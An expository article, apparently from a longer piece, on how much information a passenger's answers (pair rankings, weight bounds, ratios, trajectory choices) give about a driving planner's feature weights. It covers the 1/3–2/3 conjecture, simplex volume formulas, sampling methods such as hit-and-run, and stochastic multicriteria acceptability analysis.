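The program should ask about heading and speed, because that question gives about twice as much information on average as the one about heading and the right-hand lane. Finding the split for every pair takes little extra work. Gupta uses a method by De Loof, De Meyer and De Baets that counts once from the top and once from the bottom. At each point where a feature could join the ranking, the method multiplies the number of ways to reach that point by the number of ways to finish, which gives the number of rankings that pass through it. Adding the relevant products gives the count for each pair.

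A good pair exists here, and one may always exist. The 1/3–2/3 conjecture is that every partial order that is not yet a full ranking has a pair for which each answer has a probability between one third and two thirds. Brightwell (1999), in *Balanced pairs in partial orders*, traces it to a 1968 paper by Kislitsyn. Fredman and Linial later proposed it independently, and all three were interested in sorting. If the conjecture is true, there is always a pair question that removes at least a third of the remaining rankings, whatever the answer, and gives at least 0.92 bits of information on average.

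One third is the best possible guarantee in general, as an example with three features shows. If we know only that speed ranks above lane keeping, distance can rank above both, between them or below both, so comparing it with either feature splits the three rankings one to two. When more features are already ranked, comparing a new one with a feature near the middle can split the possible rankings more evenly. For example, comparing a tenth feature with the fifth of nine ranked ones splits its ten possible positions exactly in half.

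### What mathematicians have proved

Comparing the features' average positions is a practical way to find a good pair to ask about. In the five-feature example, the average positions, counted from the top, are 1.3 for distance, 2.1 for the right-hand lane, 2.9 for lane keeping, 4.2 for speed and 4.4 for heading. Speed and heading have the closest averages, and they are also the best pair to ask about.

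The order polytope shows why this tends to work. A question about two features cuts the polytope along the plane where their coordinates are equal. If the features have the same average position, the plane passes through the polytope's centroid. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or 36.8%, on each side. Aires and Kahn (2025), in *Balancing Extensions in Posets of Large Width*, use this result to find well-balanced pairs in several large families of orders. But an order may have no two features with the same average position.

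In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks addressed the gap by proving that if the average positions of two unordered features differ by at most one place, each answer has a probability of at least 3/11, or 27.3%. In 1995 Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised the bound to (5 − √5)/10, or 27.6%, by considering three features within two places of each other. The remaining distance from the conjecture is small for a program that asks questions, because a question with a 27.6% to 72.4% split still gives 0.85 bits on average.

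The 1995 bound then stood for three decades because its proof also covers infinite orders, and for those it is the best possible. In a list that is endless in both directions, with each feature unordered only against its two immediate neighbours, the best pair splits 27.6% to 72.4%. A finite stretch of the same list has a better pair near each end, where the split approaches 38.2% to 61.8%.

Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3-2/3 Conjecture*, used the ends of the list to improve the 1995 bound. They line the features up by average position and measure how far each average is from the feature's place in the line. The difference is almost zero in the middle of a long stretch of the list above, but not near the ends. Choosing three features that include the one with the largest difference gives a better bound. If every feature is unordered against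 at most seven others, the guaranteed improvement is about 2 × 10⁻²³. Separate arguments extend a tiny improvement to the remaining finite orders. The full conjecture was still open at the end of October 2026, and Aires and colleagues wrote that they would be astonished to see it resolved soon.

Gupta used a computer to check all 1,338,193,159,771 partial orders on 14 elements, treating orders that differ only in their labels as one, and found none that violates the conjecture. Earlier work had covered smaller orders, so with 14 or fewer features, some pair question always removes at least a third of the remaining rankings, whichever answer the passenger gives.

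The check also found that the worst case, where the best question splits the remaining rankings exactly one to two, is rare. With up to 14 features, it occurs only when the order is a stack of single features and three-feature groups like the one above, with one pair known and the third feature free. Only 128 of the orders on 14 features have this form. In every other unfinished order of up to 14 features, the less likely answer to the best question has a probability of at least 34.9%. Gupta also verified a stronger property, the Gold Partition Conjecture. It requires two questions, chosen in advance, such that the number of rankings left after the first plus the number left after both never exceeds the number at the start. This property limits how many questions a complete sort needs.

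In longer lists, the best question can split the remaining rankings more evenly when many features are unordered. The width of a partial ranking is the size of the largest set of features in which no pair has a known order. Kahn and Saks conjectured in 1984 that the best split approaches one half as the width grows, and Aires proved it in September 2026. The proof shows that a wide enough partial ranking must contain at least one of two patterns, each of which includes a pair whose two possible orders are almost equally likely. One pattern is a group of features whose possible rankings are all almost equally likely. The other is a group in an almost fixed order, plus one more feature that is almost equally likely to fall into any of the gaps.

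The result also extends to narrow orders where one feature hasn't been ranked against many of the others, as when a new feature joins a long ranked list. These results hold in the limit, so with ten or twenty features, computing the splits directly is better.

### When the passenger stops answering

If the passenger stops before the ranking is complete, filling in each missing pair with its more likely answer can fail to produce a ranking. In some partial orders, A outranks B in most of the remaining rankings, B outranks C in most, and C outranks A in most. Gupta's tables list five partial orders on nine elements with a cycle of this kind or a longer one, and about 3.6 in every 10,000 on 14 elements. Sorting the features by their average position in the remaining rankings never produces a cycle. It also always agrees with what the passenger has said, because a feature above another in the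 partial order is above it in every remaining ranking.

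## How much do bounds and ratios leave?

A passenger who ranks distance to other cars first has not said how much more it matters than the other features. The passenger can add this with a bound, such as "distance should have at least 30% of the weight", or a ratio, such as "distance matters at least twice as much as lane keeping". Tervonen's *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2007) lists bounds, ratios and rankings among the statements that analysts turn into constraints on the weights. Van Valkenhoef's *Constraint formulation utility functions* documents software with a separate function for each.

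The shares below assume a uniform prior. Unlike the share for a full ranking, they can change under other exchangeable priors.

### Minimum weights

A weight of at least 0.3 for distance rules out a strip of the triangle along the side opposite the distance corner. This leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Its sides are 0.7 times as long, so it has 0.7² = 49% of the area.

With n features, a minimum of a for one weight leaves a copy of the simplex with edges 1 − a times as long. The simplex has n − 1 dimensions, so the share kept is

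(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

Requiring a given feature's weight to be at least 0.3 leaves 24% of the simplex with five features and 4% with ten. When more features share the same total, a given feature is less likely to get 30% of it.

Minimums on several features fix part of the total weight, which is one, and leave the rest free. If the minimums add up to s, the share of possible weight lists that remains is (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of features. Tervonen uses the same split to draw random weights that respect the minimums, by dividing the free part at random and then adding each feature's minimum. If the minimums add up to more than one, no list of weights satisfies them.

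Even small minimums can remove most of the space. With ten features, a minimum of 0.05 on one of them keeps 63% of the space and gives 0.67 bits. The same minimum on all ten fixes where half the total weight goes, so it keeps 1/512 of the space and gives nine bits, more than ten times as many as one minimum gives. Each minimum leaves less weight for the other features, so the next minimum is less likely to hold by chance.

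### Maximum weights and intervals

A maximum of b on one weight keeps everything that a minimum of b would remove:

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹

Knowing that a particular feature's weight is at most 0.3 leaves 76% of the possible reward functions when there are five features and 96% when there are ten. The average weight among n features is 1/n, so on a long list few features have a weight above 0.3 anyway.

Requiring one of n weights to lie between a and b keeps a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹ of the space, which depends on the interval's position as well as its width. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of an average grade whose weight must lie between 70% and 80%. This interval keeps a tenth of the space with two criteria, a twentieth with three, and about 1 part in 52,000 with ten. With ten criteria, an interval from 5% to 15% keeps 40% of the space,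 because the criterion's weight is roughly an equal share, or 10%, in many of the possible weight lists.

Suppose none of three features may have more than half the weight. Each maximum cuts a smaller triangle, with a quarter of the area, off one corner of the triangle of possible weights. The three smaller triangles don't overlap, so a quarter of the original area remains.

If the maximum is below one half, two features can exceed it at once and the removed corners overlap. Subtracting every corner then counts the overlaps twice, so we add them back, correct for triple overlaps, and so on. For a common maximum of b, this method of inclusion and exclusion gives

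1 − n(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + C(n, 2)(1 − 2b)ⁿ⁻¹ − C(n, 3)(1 − 3b)ⁿ⁻¹ + …

The series stops when the number in brackets reaches zero. Every term comes from the formula for minimums. For example, the region where two particular features both exceed b is a copy of the simplex with edges 1 − 2b times as long.

Tervonen gives the same series for the share that the maximums remove. The thesis discards random weight lists that break the maximums, on the grounds that maximums cut off a relatively small tip of the simplex, though Tervonen also warns that they can slow the calculation a great deal. With ten features, this method would discard only 2% of the lists at a common maximum of 0.5, but 92% at a maximum of 0.2.

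When there are also minimums, we can subtract them first and rescale what is left. Suppose each of three weights must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The minimums add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute and restricts the weights to a smaller triangle with 0.4² = 16% of the original area. Each feature can take at most 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, or three quarters of it. This maximum keeps 1 − 3 × 0.25² = 81% of the smaller triangle, or 13% of the original. A maximum above 0.6 would remove nothing, because the minimums on the other two weights already limit each weight to 0.6.

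### Ratios between two weights

The statement "speed matters at least twice as much as lane keeping" cuts the triangle along a line from the distance corner to the point on the opposite side where speed has two thirds of the weight and lane keeping has one third. That point divides the side in the ratio one to two. The two pieces of the triangle have the same height, so their areas are in the same ratio. The statement keeps the smaller piece, which is one third of the triangle.

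In general, "at least r times as important" keeps

1/(1 + r)

This share is the same for any number of features, because the cut passes through the corner of every feature the statement doesn't mention. "At least three times" keeps a quarter, and "at least nine times" keeps a tenth. With r = 1, the statement is an ordinary ordering and keeps half.

Two weights are within a factor r of each other if neither is more than r times the other. Removing both extremes leaves

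1 − 2/(1 + r) = (r − 1)/(r + 1)

For r = 2 this is also one third. Under the prior, the passenger is therefore equally likely to say that speed matters at least twice as much as lane keeping, that lane keeping matters at least twice as much as speed, or that neither is true. Salo and Hämäläinen give an example of the third answer in *Preference Programming*, where attribute B has between half and twice the weight of attribute A. This answer gives 1.58 bits, more than the one bit from an ordering, although it leaves open which attribute matters more. Narrower ranges give more information, and "within 10%" (r = 1.1) keeps only 4.8%.

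### The determinant rule

In the geometric proof for a full ranking, the corners of the ranking cell were the columns of a matrix, and the determinant of the matrix was the share kept. The same method works for any region of the simplex with exactly n corners. It isn't necessary to make each corner's weights add up to one first. We can write any list with the right proportions as a column of a matrix M, and then divide by the column sums s₁, s₂, … , sₙ:

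share kept = |det M| / (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)

Doubling a column doubles both the determinant and that column's sum, so the share stays the same.

Consider a ranking of four features in which each weight is at least twice the next. To find the corners, we turn all but one of the conditions (including the condition that the last weight is not negative) into equalities. This gives four lists:

(1, 0, 0, 0)
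(2, 1, 0, 0)
(4, 2, 1, 0)
(8, 4, 2, 1)

The matrix with these as columns is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1. Its columns sum to 1, 3, 7 and 15, so the share kept is 1/(1 × 3 × 7 × 15) = 1/315, compared with 1/24 for the plain ranking. The centre of the region moves from weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 to 0.69, 0.22, 0.07 and 0.02.

For n features and a ratio of r, column k adds up to 1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹, and the share is 1 divided by the product of these sums. Setting r = 1 gives 1/n! again. With r = 2, the share is 1/9,765 for five features and about 1 part in 10¹⁶ for ten. For ten features, the statement also limits the last weight to at most 1/1,023, and few people are likely to mean something that strong. In Olson's example of computer stores, the ratio judgements put seven criteria in order, but only one of the six steps between neighbours was larger than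 a factor of two.

Llamazares works out the corners for other patterns of weights, which come from research on how many points a voting system should give for each place. One pattern requires w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃ ≥ 4w₄ for four features, so the minimum ratio between neighbouring weights falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 down the list. This keeps 0.73% of the simplex, by the determinant rule. Another pattern requires the gaps between neighbouring weights to shrink down the list, with the last weight no larger than the gap between it and the weight before it. This keeps 1/180 of the simplex, or about 0.56%.

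### Rankings with minimum weights or gaps

Suppose the passenger gives a full ranking and adds that every feature has a weight of at least l. The minimums leave a smaller copy of the simplex, and they treat all the features alike, so each ranking still has an equal share of it. The two answers together keep

(1 − nl)ⁿ⁻¹/n!

With five features and a minimum weight of 0.05 for each, the ranking and the minimum together leave 1 part in 379 of the original set of reward functions. The total information in bits is exactly the sum of what the ranking and the minimum each provide.

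A minimum weight for a particular feature repeats some of the information in the ranking. On its own, "distance has at least half the weight" keeps a quarter of the triangle and provides two bits of information. If the passenger has already ranked the three features with distance first, the same statement keeps three quarters of the ranking cell and adds only 0.42 bits, because a feature with more than half the weight must rank first.

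The passenger could also say that each weight exceeds the next by at least some gap g. The last feature can then have zero weight, but the one above it needs at least g, the next at least 2g, and so on. These minimum weights add up to gn(n − 1)/2, so the share of possible weightings that remains is (1 − gn(n − 1)/2)ⁿ⁻¹/n!. With five features, a gap of 0.05 leaves 1/1,920 of them. With ten features, that gap is impossible because the weights would have to add up to at least 2.25 instead of 1.

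### Comparing the answers

| Answer | Share kept, 5 features | Bits, 3 features | Bits, 5 features | Bits, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature outranks another | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One feature at least twice as important as another | 33% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Two features within a factor of two | 33% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| One weight at least 0.3 | 24% | 1.03 | 2.06 | 4.63 |
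| One weight at most 0.3 | 76% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| One weight between 0.2 and 0.3 | 17% | 2.74 | 2.56 | 3.41 |
| Every weight at least 0.05 | 32% | 0.47 | 1.66 | 9.00 |
| Every weight at most 0.5 | 69% | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Full ranking | 0.83% | 2.58 | 6.91 | 21.79 |
| Full ranking, every weight at least 0.05 | 0.26% | 3.05 | 8.57 | 30.79 |
| Full ranking, each weight at least twice the next | 0.010% | 4.39 | 13.25 | 53.21 |

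A numerical bound can give more or less information than an ordering, depending on where it falls among the weights that were already likely. An ordering of two features halves the simplex, which gives one bit, however many features there are. A minimum on a feature's weight halves it only at one level, which is 0.29 for three features, 0.16 for five and 0.07 for ten. A minimum below that level gives less than one bit and a higher one gives more, while the reverse is true for a maximum.

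A single bound, however precise, gives little information about the other features. With ten features, knowing that distance has at least half the weight gives nine bits, compared with 3.3 for knowing that it ranks first. But the bound leaves the order of the other nine features open. A full ranking gives more than twice as many bits as the bound, even though it includes no numerical weights.

### How analysts obtain the numbers

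Swing weighting is a common way to ask for weights. *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2015) describes the steps. The passenger first imagines a drive that is as bad as possible on every feature, one that is slow, badly centred in its lane and close to other cars. The passenger then scores the improvement from raising each feature, one at a time, from its worst level to its best. Scores of 100 for distance, 60 for lane keeping and 40 for speed, divided by their total, give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The question about each feature's importance therefore specifies the feature's range. Critics had faulted an earlier method, SMART, for leaving the range out.

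Exact scores would leave a single point of the simplex, but Danielson and Ekenberg say that people do not naturally hold their beliefs as precise numbers. *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo, 2005) describes a method that lets people answer with intervals instead and choose any feature as the reference for the ratios. Suppose the passenger gives distance 100 points, lane keeping between 50 and 70, and speed between 30 and 50. The remaining region has four corners. The determinant rule works only for triangles, but we can build the region from those.

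If lane keeping has at least p times the weight of distance, and speed at least q times, the determinant rule gives a share of 1/(1 + p + q). Subtracting the lists that exceed either upper limit, and adding back those that exceed both, gives

1/1.8 − 1/2.0 − 1/2.0 + 1/2.2 = 1/99

The intervals are 20 points wide, yet they give 6.6 bits of information, compared with 2.6 for the ranking. They also imply the ranking, because they overlap only at 50.

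*Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences* (Troffaes and Sahlin, 2017) replaces scores with gambles, on the grounds that scores have no direct meaning as choices. The passenger might choose between a guaranteed improvement in lane keeping and a gamble that improves distance with some probability and otherwise changes nothing. If the passenger takes the guaranteed improvement when the probability is 50% or lower, takes the gamble when it is 70% or higher, and can't decide in between, then lane keeping has between 0.5 and 0.7 times the weight of distance.

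The worst drive imaginable may be hard to judge, so Troffaes and Sahlin also allow comparisons of small changes from a normal state. In their example, which is about removing an invasive species from a water system, the weights are set relative to the weight on the method's effect on living things. They are 0.7 to 0.8 for how long the effects last, 0.4 to 0.5 for experience with the method and 0.1 to 0.3 for feasibility. These three intervals leave about 1 part in 2,700 of the simplex, a reduction of 11.4 bits. Ranking the same four attributes gives a reduction of 4.6 bits.

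An interval can also represent disagreement. In *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020), the members of a group agree on a reference criterion, and each gives exact weights relative to it. The lowest and highest weights for each criterion set its range, so a range can be wide even when no one is unsure.

In CAR, Danielson and Ekenberg's own method, the passenger gives the number of steps between neighbouring features in a ranking instead of numerical weights. If distance is one step above lane keeping, and lane keeping one step above speed, their formula gives weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17. Putting distance two steps above lane keeping changes them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. But the extra step does not rule out any weights, because it only means that some value lies between the two weights, which is true of any two unequal numbers. The share kept is still 1/6, unless the passenger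 also says how large a step is, for example a factor of at least 1.5.

People can easily contradict their own numerical answers by accident. Suppose a passenger says that distance has at least twice the weight of lane keeping, and lane keeping at least twice the weight of speed. Distance must then have at least four times the weight of speed. If the passenger later says it has "about three times" the weight of speed, no set of weights fits all the answers. Salo and Hämäläinen describe two remedies. An analyst can ask the person to withdraw or change earlier answers, but this may undermine trust in the others. The analyst can also show the person, before each question, the range that the earlier answers still allow.

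All these methods ask people about the weights. Arcidiacono and colleagues point out that this assumes people understand the model and what its weights do. In *Entropy-optimal weight constraint elicitation with additive multi-attribute utility models*, Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen (2016) instead ask people to choose between two complete alternatives. Their program selects the pair with the highest expected information gain.

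## How is the share computed when no formula fits?

A passenger might rank some of the features, put a lower limit on one weight, and then choose between two trajectories. Each statement still cuts the simplex along a flat surface, but the region left after all the cuts can have many corners, and no short formula gives its volume. A computer can estimate the share by drawing weight lists at random and calculating the fraction that agree with every statement.

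A case with a known answer is useful for testing the methods. Suppose the passenger ranks five features and adds that the top one has a weight of at least 0.4. The largest weight is at least 0.4 in 5 × 0.6⁴ − 10 × 0.2⁴ = 63.2% of the simplex, by the formula for bounds. All 120 rankings take up equal shares of that region, so the two answers together leave 0.632/120 = 0.53% of the simplex and give 7.57 bits.

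### Drawing and counting

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln u.
2. Divide each result by the sum of them all, which gives one weight list.
3. Check whether the list agrees with every statement.
4. Repeat this N times and divide the number of lists that pass by N.

The numbers in the first step have an exponential distribution. *Uniform sampling on/in a unit simplex*, a piece of code for the statistics language R, draws weights in the same way. The probability density of n independent exponential numbers is e raised to minus their sum, so all lists with the same sum are equally likely. Dividing by the sum preserves this, which makes the prior uniform. Ordinary random numbers between 0 and 1 would favour the centre of the triangle, and the program would then estimate that "none of three features has more than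 half the weight" keeps half of the triangle instead of a quarter.

*Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) describes a wider family of priors, the Dirichlet distributions, which have one parameter per feature. Setting every parameter to 1 gives the uniform prior. Raising them all to the same larger value moves the weights towards the centre of the simplex, and lowering them all to the same smaller value moves the weights towards the corners. The same procedure can measure shares under these other priors.

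If the true share is p, the standard error of an estimate from N draws is √(p(1 − p)/N), and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of p. Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws are enough to get within 0.01 of the true share with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many features there are.

### Why small shares need so many draws

An error of 0.01 is useless when the share itself is 0.005. The number of bits depends on the relative error: overestimating a share by 10% lowers the bits by about 0.14, whether the share is a half or a millionth. The relative standard error is

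√((1 − p)/(pN))

When the share p is small, the relative error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of lists that pass. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 passes, or 100/p draws. That is about 19,000 draws for the test case, 360 million for a full ranking of ten features, and 48 billion for a full ranking of twelve.

Too few draws can also make the result look more certain than it is. If a program tests a ranking of ten features with 9,604 draws, almost certainly none will pass, and both the estimated share and its standard error will be zero. Zero passes in N draws means that the share is probably below 3/N, the upper limit at 95% confidence. In this example, this limit implies that the ranking gives at least 11.6 bits, while the true figure is 21.8.

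### Sorting the draws

A program can impose a full ranking without rejecting any draws by sorting each weight list from largest to smallest and giving the largest weight to the top feature, the next to the second, and so on. Sorting maps all n! ranking cells onto one, and because the cells have the same size and shape, the sorted lists are spread evenly over that cell. Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen's R software offers this option (*Package ‘hitandrun’*, 2022).

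The program then only has to test the sorted lists against the other statements and multiply the share that pass by 1/n!. In the test case, 63.2% of the sorted lists pass, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 60 draws instead of 19,000.

| Draws | Relative error without sorting | Relative error with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 4.3% | 0.2% |

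Sorting also works for a partial ranking. For each draw, the program picks uniformly at random one of the e full rankings that agree with the passenger's statements, and arranges the sorted weights in that order. It then multiplies by e/n! instead of 1/n!.

Combining sorting with other shortcuts can bias the sample. A program might impose the test case's minimum of 0.4 by setting that weight aside before it draws, and then sort the weights. Lists in which the top two weights both exceed 0.4 would then appear twice as often as they should, because either weight could have been the one with the minimum. This problem doesn't arise when every feature has the same minimum.

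### Adding one statement at a time

When sorting does not help, a program can estimate a small share as a product of larger ones. It estimates the share that the first statement keeps, then the share of the remaining region that the second statement keeps, and so on, and multiplies the results. In the test case, the four steps of the ranking keep 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of what was left before each step, and the minimum weight keeps 0.632 of what remains. The product is again 0.632/120.

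Each of these shares is large enough to estimate with few draws. If each stage uses its own draws, the square of the total relative error is roughly the sum of the squares of the stages' relative errors. For a total error of 10% over five stages, each stage can therefore have an error of about 4.5%, which takes about 5,300 draws in total. The reduction in draws is far greater when the overall share is smaller. A ranking of ten features has nine stages, which keep 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. Estimating its share in stages takes about 40,000 draws instead of 360 million. If a single statement keeps only a tiny share, the program can tighten the statement gradually, for example by requiring a minimum weight of 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3.

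Each stage after the first needs random weight lists from inside the region that satisfies the earlier statements. Drawing from the whole simplex and discarding the lists outside that region would bring back the original problem. Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen's software can instead draw from the smallest box around the region and discard the points outside the region, but this also wastes more draws as the number of features grows. For example, if a program draws nine of ten weights independently between 0 and 1, only 1 in 362,880 draws will have a sum of at most 1, on average.

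### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run is a method for drawing points from inside a region by moving around in it at random. It works as follows:

1. Start at a point inside the region.
2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find where the line through the point in that direction leaves the region at each end.
4. Move to a random point on the line between those two ends, with every position equally likely.
5. Repeat from the new point.

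Van Valkenhoef and Tervonen use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for a starting weight list that agrees with every statement by as wide a margin as possible. *Distributional statistics of nonequilibrium* (2026), a physics paper that samples probability distributions with a fixed average energy, starts from an average of the region's corners. To choose a direction, it draws one random number per coordinate from a bell curve and subtracts their mean from each. The numbers then add up to zero, so moving in that direction doesn't change the total weight.

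Suppose the passenger has ranked distance first, lane keeping second and speed third, and the current weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program draws 0.9, −0.3 and 0, whose mean is 0.2, so the direction is 0.7, −0.5 and −0.2. After a move of length t, the weights are

0.5 + 0.7t, 0.3 − 0.5t, 0.2 − 0.2t

Distance has a larger weight than lane keeping as long as t is more than −0.167, and lane keeping has a larger weight than speed as long as t is less than 0.333. The program picks a random t between these limits. If it picks 0.1, the new weights are 0.57 for distance, 0.25 for lane keeping and 0.18 for speed.

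In the long run, the points are spread evenly over the region, wherever the program starts. But each point depends on the one before, so consecutive points tend to be similar. In a long, narrow region, most lines soon hit a side, so the moves are short and the program can take a long time to get from one end to the other. This is called poor mixing. If consecutive points have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 19 points give about as much information as one independent draw. The usual formula for the standard error makes the estimate look more than four times as precise as it is.

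Signs of poor mixing include a high correlation between points many steps apart, different averages from runs with different starting points, and an estimated share that keeps drifting. A test on a region with a known centre can also reveal poor mixing. For five ranked features, for example, the average weights should approach 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.09 and 0.04.

The common remedy is to keep only points that are a set number of steps apart. Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues (2013) found in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* that the necessary spacing for n features is (n − 1)³ steps, which is 64 for five features and 729 for ten. They also found that the correlation between points is a suitable check. The R software defaults to a shorter spacing of 26 steps for five features and 420 for ten.

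These steps add to the computation needed to multiply shares. At the default spacing, the test case would take more than 100,000 steps, so the 19,000 plain draws require less computation. A ranking of ten features would take about 17 million steps, compared with 360 million plain draws. Hit-and-run is therefore worth using mainly when the share is very small and sorting can't handle most of the calculation.

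Some answers, such as "speed matters exactly twice as much as lane keeping", leave a region with no volume. Its share is zero under a uniform prior, but typical weights from it may still be useful to a planner. *Notes on 'Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation'* (Van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and Postmus, 2014) extended the method to such exact conditions.

### Exact volumes

Software can calculate the volume of a flat-sided region exactly, whereas sampling always leaves some error. Bruns (2021), in *Polytope volume in Normaliz*, describes a program that avoids rounding by using fractions of whole numbers. Its basic method cuts the region into simplices, finds the volume of each from a determinant and adds the volumes. Bruns recommends this method for shapes with few corners. For shapes with many corners and very few sides, the program uses a method by Lawrence, which adds the volumes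 of some simplices and subtracts those of others.

Ten features and twenty statements give a region with at most 30 sides and 25,300 corners. Normaliz took seven seconds on a large server to find the volume of a 20-dimensional cube with about a million corners, so this region's volume should be easy to compute. Twenty features and forty statements could produce up to five billion corners.

The number of statements can affect the difficulty of the computation more than the number of features does. Bruns's largest examples come from the study of elections with five candidates. The proportions of voters who hold each of the 120 possible rankings form a point in the simplex for 120 features. Normaliz took 70 seconds to find the volume of a region with 124 sides. For a region with 128 sides, the preparatory stages alone took 125 hours and 646 gigabytes of memory, and the remaining stages required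 a computing cluster.

Faster programs that round their numbers can give badly wrong answers. Lawrence's method may add and subtract volumes as large as 10¹⁰⁰ to reach a tiny result. Bruns reports an example in which the program vinci, using this method, gave a volume of 9 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵. *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) reports that a bug in one of vinci's methods produced wrong or negative volumes for most shapes in vinci's own collection. Vinci's fastest general method was usually accurate on the same shapes.

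Exact calculation is practical for about ten features and a few dozen statements, and for more features if there are few statements. In *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (2014), a sampling program was already faster than vinci's quickest method on random shapes with around 15 dimensions when the input listed only their sides. Vinci's method also needs the corners, which take time and memory to find.

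### Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis

Decision analysts use the same samplers in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced for group decisions. SMAA finds the weights that would make each option the best, instead of asking people for weights and then finding the best option. The program draws a list of weights, ranks the options, records the result and repeats. An option's rank acceptability index, as Tervonen calls it, is the share of draws in which the option takes a given place. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, and represents the weights of a typical supporter.

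*Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (Tervonen and Lahdelma, 2007) sets out the algorithms, including sorting for rankings and similarly simple methods for minimum and maximum weights. Tervonen and colleagues introduced hit-and-run because no efficient method existed for other statements, such as approximate ratios, or for arbitrary combinations of statements. Small shares are a problem here too, because only the draws in which an option comes first contribute to its central weights. If that happens in 5% of draws, Tervonen's formula requires 192,080 draws instead of 9,604.

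One application was choosing lifts for an office building with 19 occupied floors. The ten possible configurations were compared on six criteria: cost, floor area and four measures of waiting and journey times. The four time measures were closely correlated, so they would have dominated the result if all weights had been equally likely. Tervonen and colleagues therefore required weights of at least 0.1 each for cost and floor area, which keeps 0.8⁵ = 33% of the simplex. After 100,000 draws, they eliminated half of the configurations, identified four good ones and recommended one of these as a compromise.

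SMAA only compares options within the remaining region, so it does not need the share that the passenger's earlier answers kept. But a program can use the same set of draws to estimate how much of the current region would be kept by each answer to any trajectory comparison it might ask about next. If trajectory B beats A in 30% of the weight lists drawn from that region, choosing B would keep about 30% of it.

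## How much does one trajectory comparison remove?

For the passenger's first choice between two trajectories, when the region is still the whole simplex, a formula gives the share kept exactly, without random draws. An error-free choice of A over B keeps the weight lists for which

d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + dₙwₙ > 0

where dᵢ is the value of feature i in A minus its value in B.

### The share formula

When no two differences are equal, each positive difference dᵢ contributes one term, which is the product of

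dᵢ/(dᵢ − dⱼ)

over all the other features j. The share kept by choosing A is the sum of these terms.

Suppose A is better than B by 2 units on speed, worse by 1 on lane keeping and worse by 3 on distance to other cars, so d = (2, −1, −3). Only speed has a positive difference, so there is one term:

2/(2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 3) = 2/3 × 2/5 = 4/15

Choosing A keeps 26.7% of the triangle and gives 1.91 bits of information, while choosing B keeps the other 73.3% and gives 0.45 bits. Multiplying all three differences by the same number would not change these percentages.

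The two fractions also give the side lengths of the region that choosing A keeps, a smaller triangle at the speed corner whose sides run two thirds of the way to the lane-keeping corner and two fifths of the way to the distance corner. For the fast drive A and the slow drive B in the first example, d = (0.6, −0.1, −0.5) and the fractions are 6/7 and 6/11. Choosing A would keep 46.8% of the full triangle, so the passenger's choice of B keeps 53.2%.

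When more than one difference is positive, some terms can be negative. For d = (3, 1, −1, −2), the terms are 0.675 and −0.083, which add up to 0.592, so choosing A keeps 59.2% of the simplex.

The proof uses the exponential random numbers that generate uniform weights. Dividing them by their sum does not change the sign of the reward gap, so the share is the probability that d₁E₁ + … + dₙEₙ is positive, where the E's are independent exponential numbers. The average of e raised to t times this sum is

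1/((1 − d₁t)(1 − d₂t) … (1 − dₙt))

Splitting this into partial fractions gives c₁/(1 − d₁t) + … + cₙ/(1 − dₙt), where cᵢ is the product in the formula. Each fraction corresponds to one exponential random variable multiplied by dᵢ, which has the same sign as dᵢ. The probability that the weighted sum is positive is therefore the sum of the cᵢ with positive dᵢ. *Simplex slicing* (2024) uses the same link to measure the area of the cut, which is proportional to the probability density of the weighted sum at zero.

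Farber and Kappeler (2006), in *Betti numbers of random manifolds*, prove the formula by sliding a flat cut across the simplex. The share of the simplex behind the cut is a polynomial in the cut's position, and the polynomial changes when the cut passes a corner. The pieces must join smoothly, which determines all the coefficients. Farber and Kappeler call the result well known and needed it to study the possible shapes of a closed chain of bars with random lengths.

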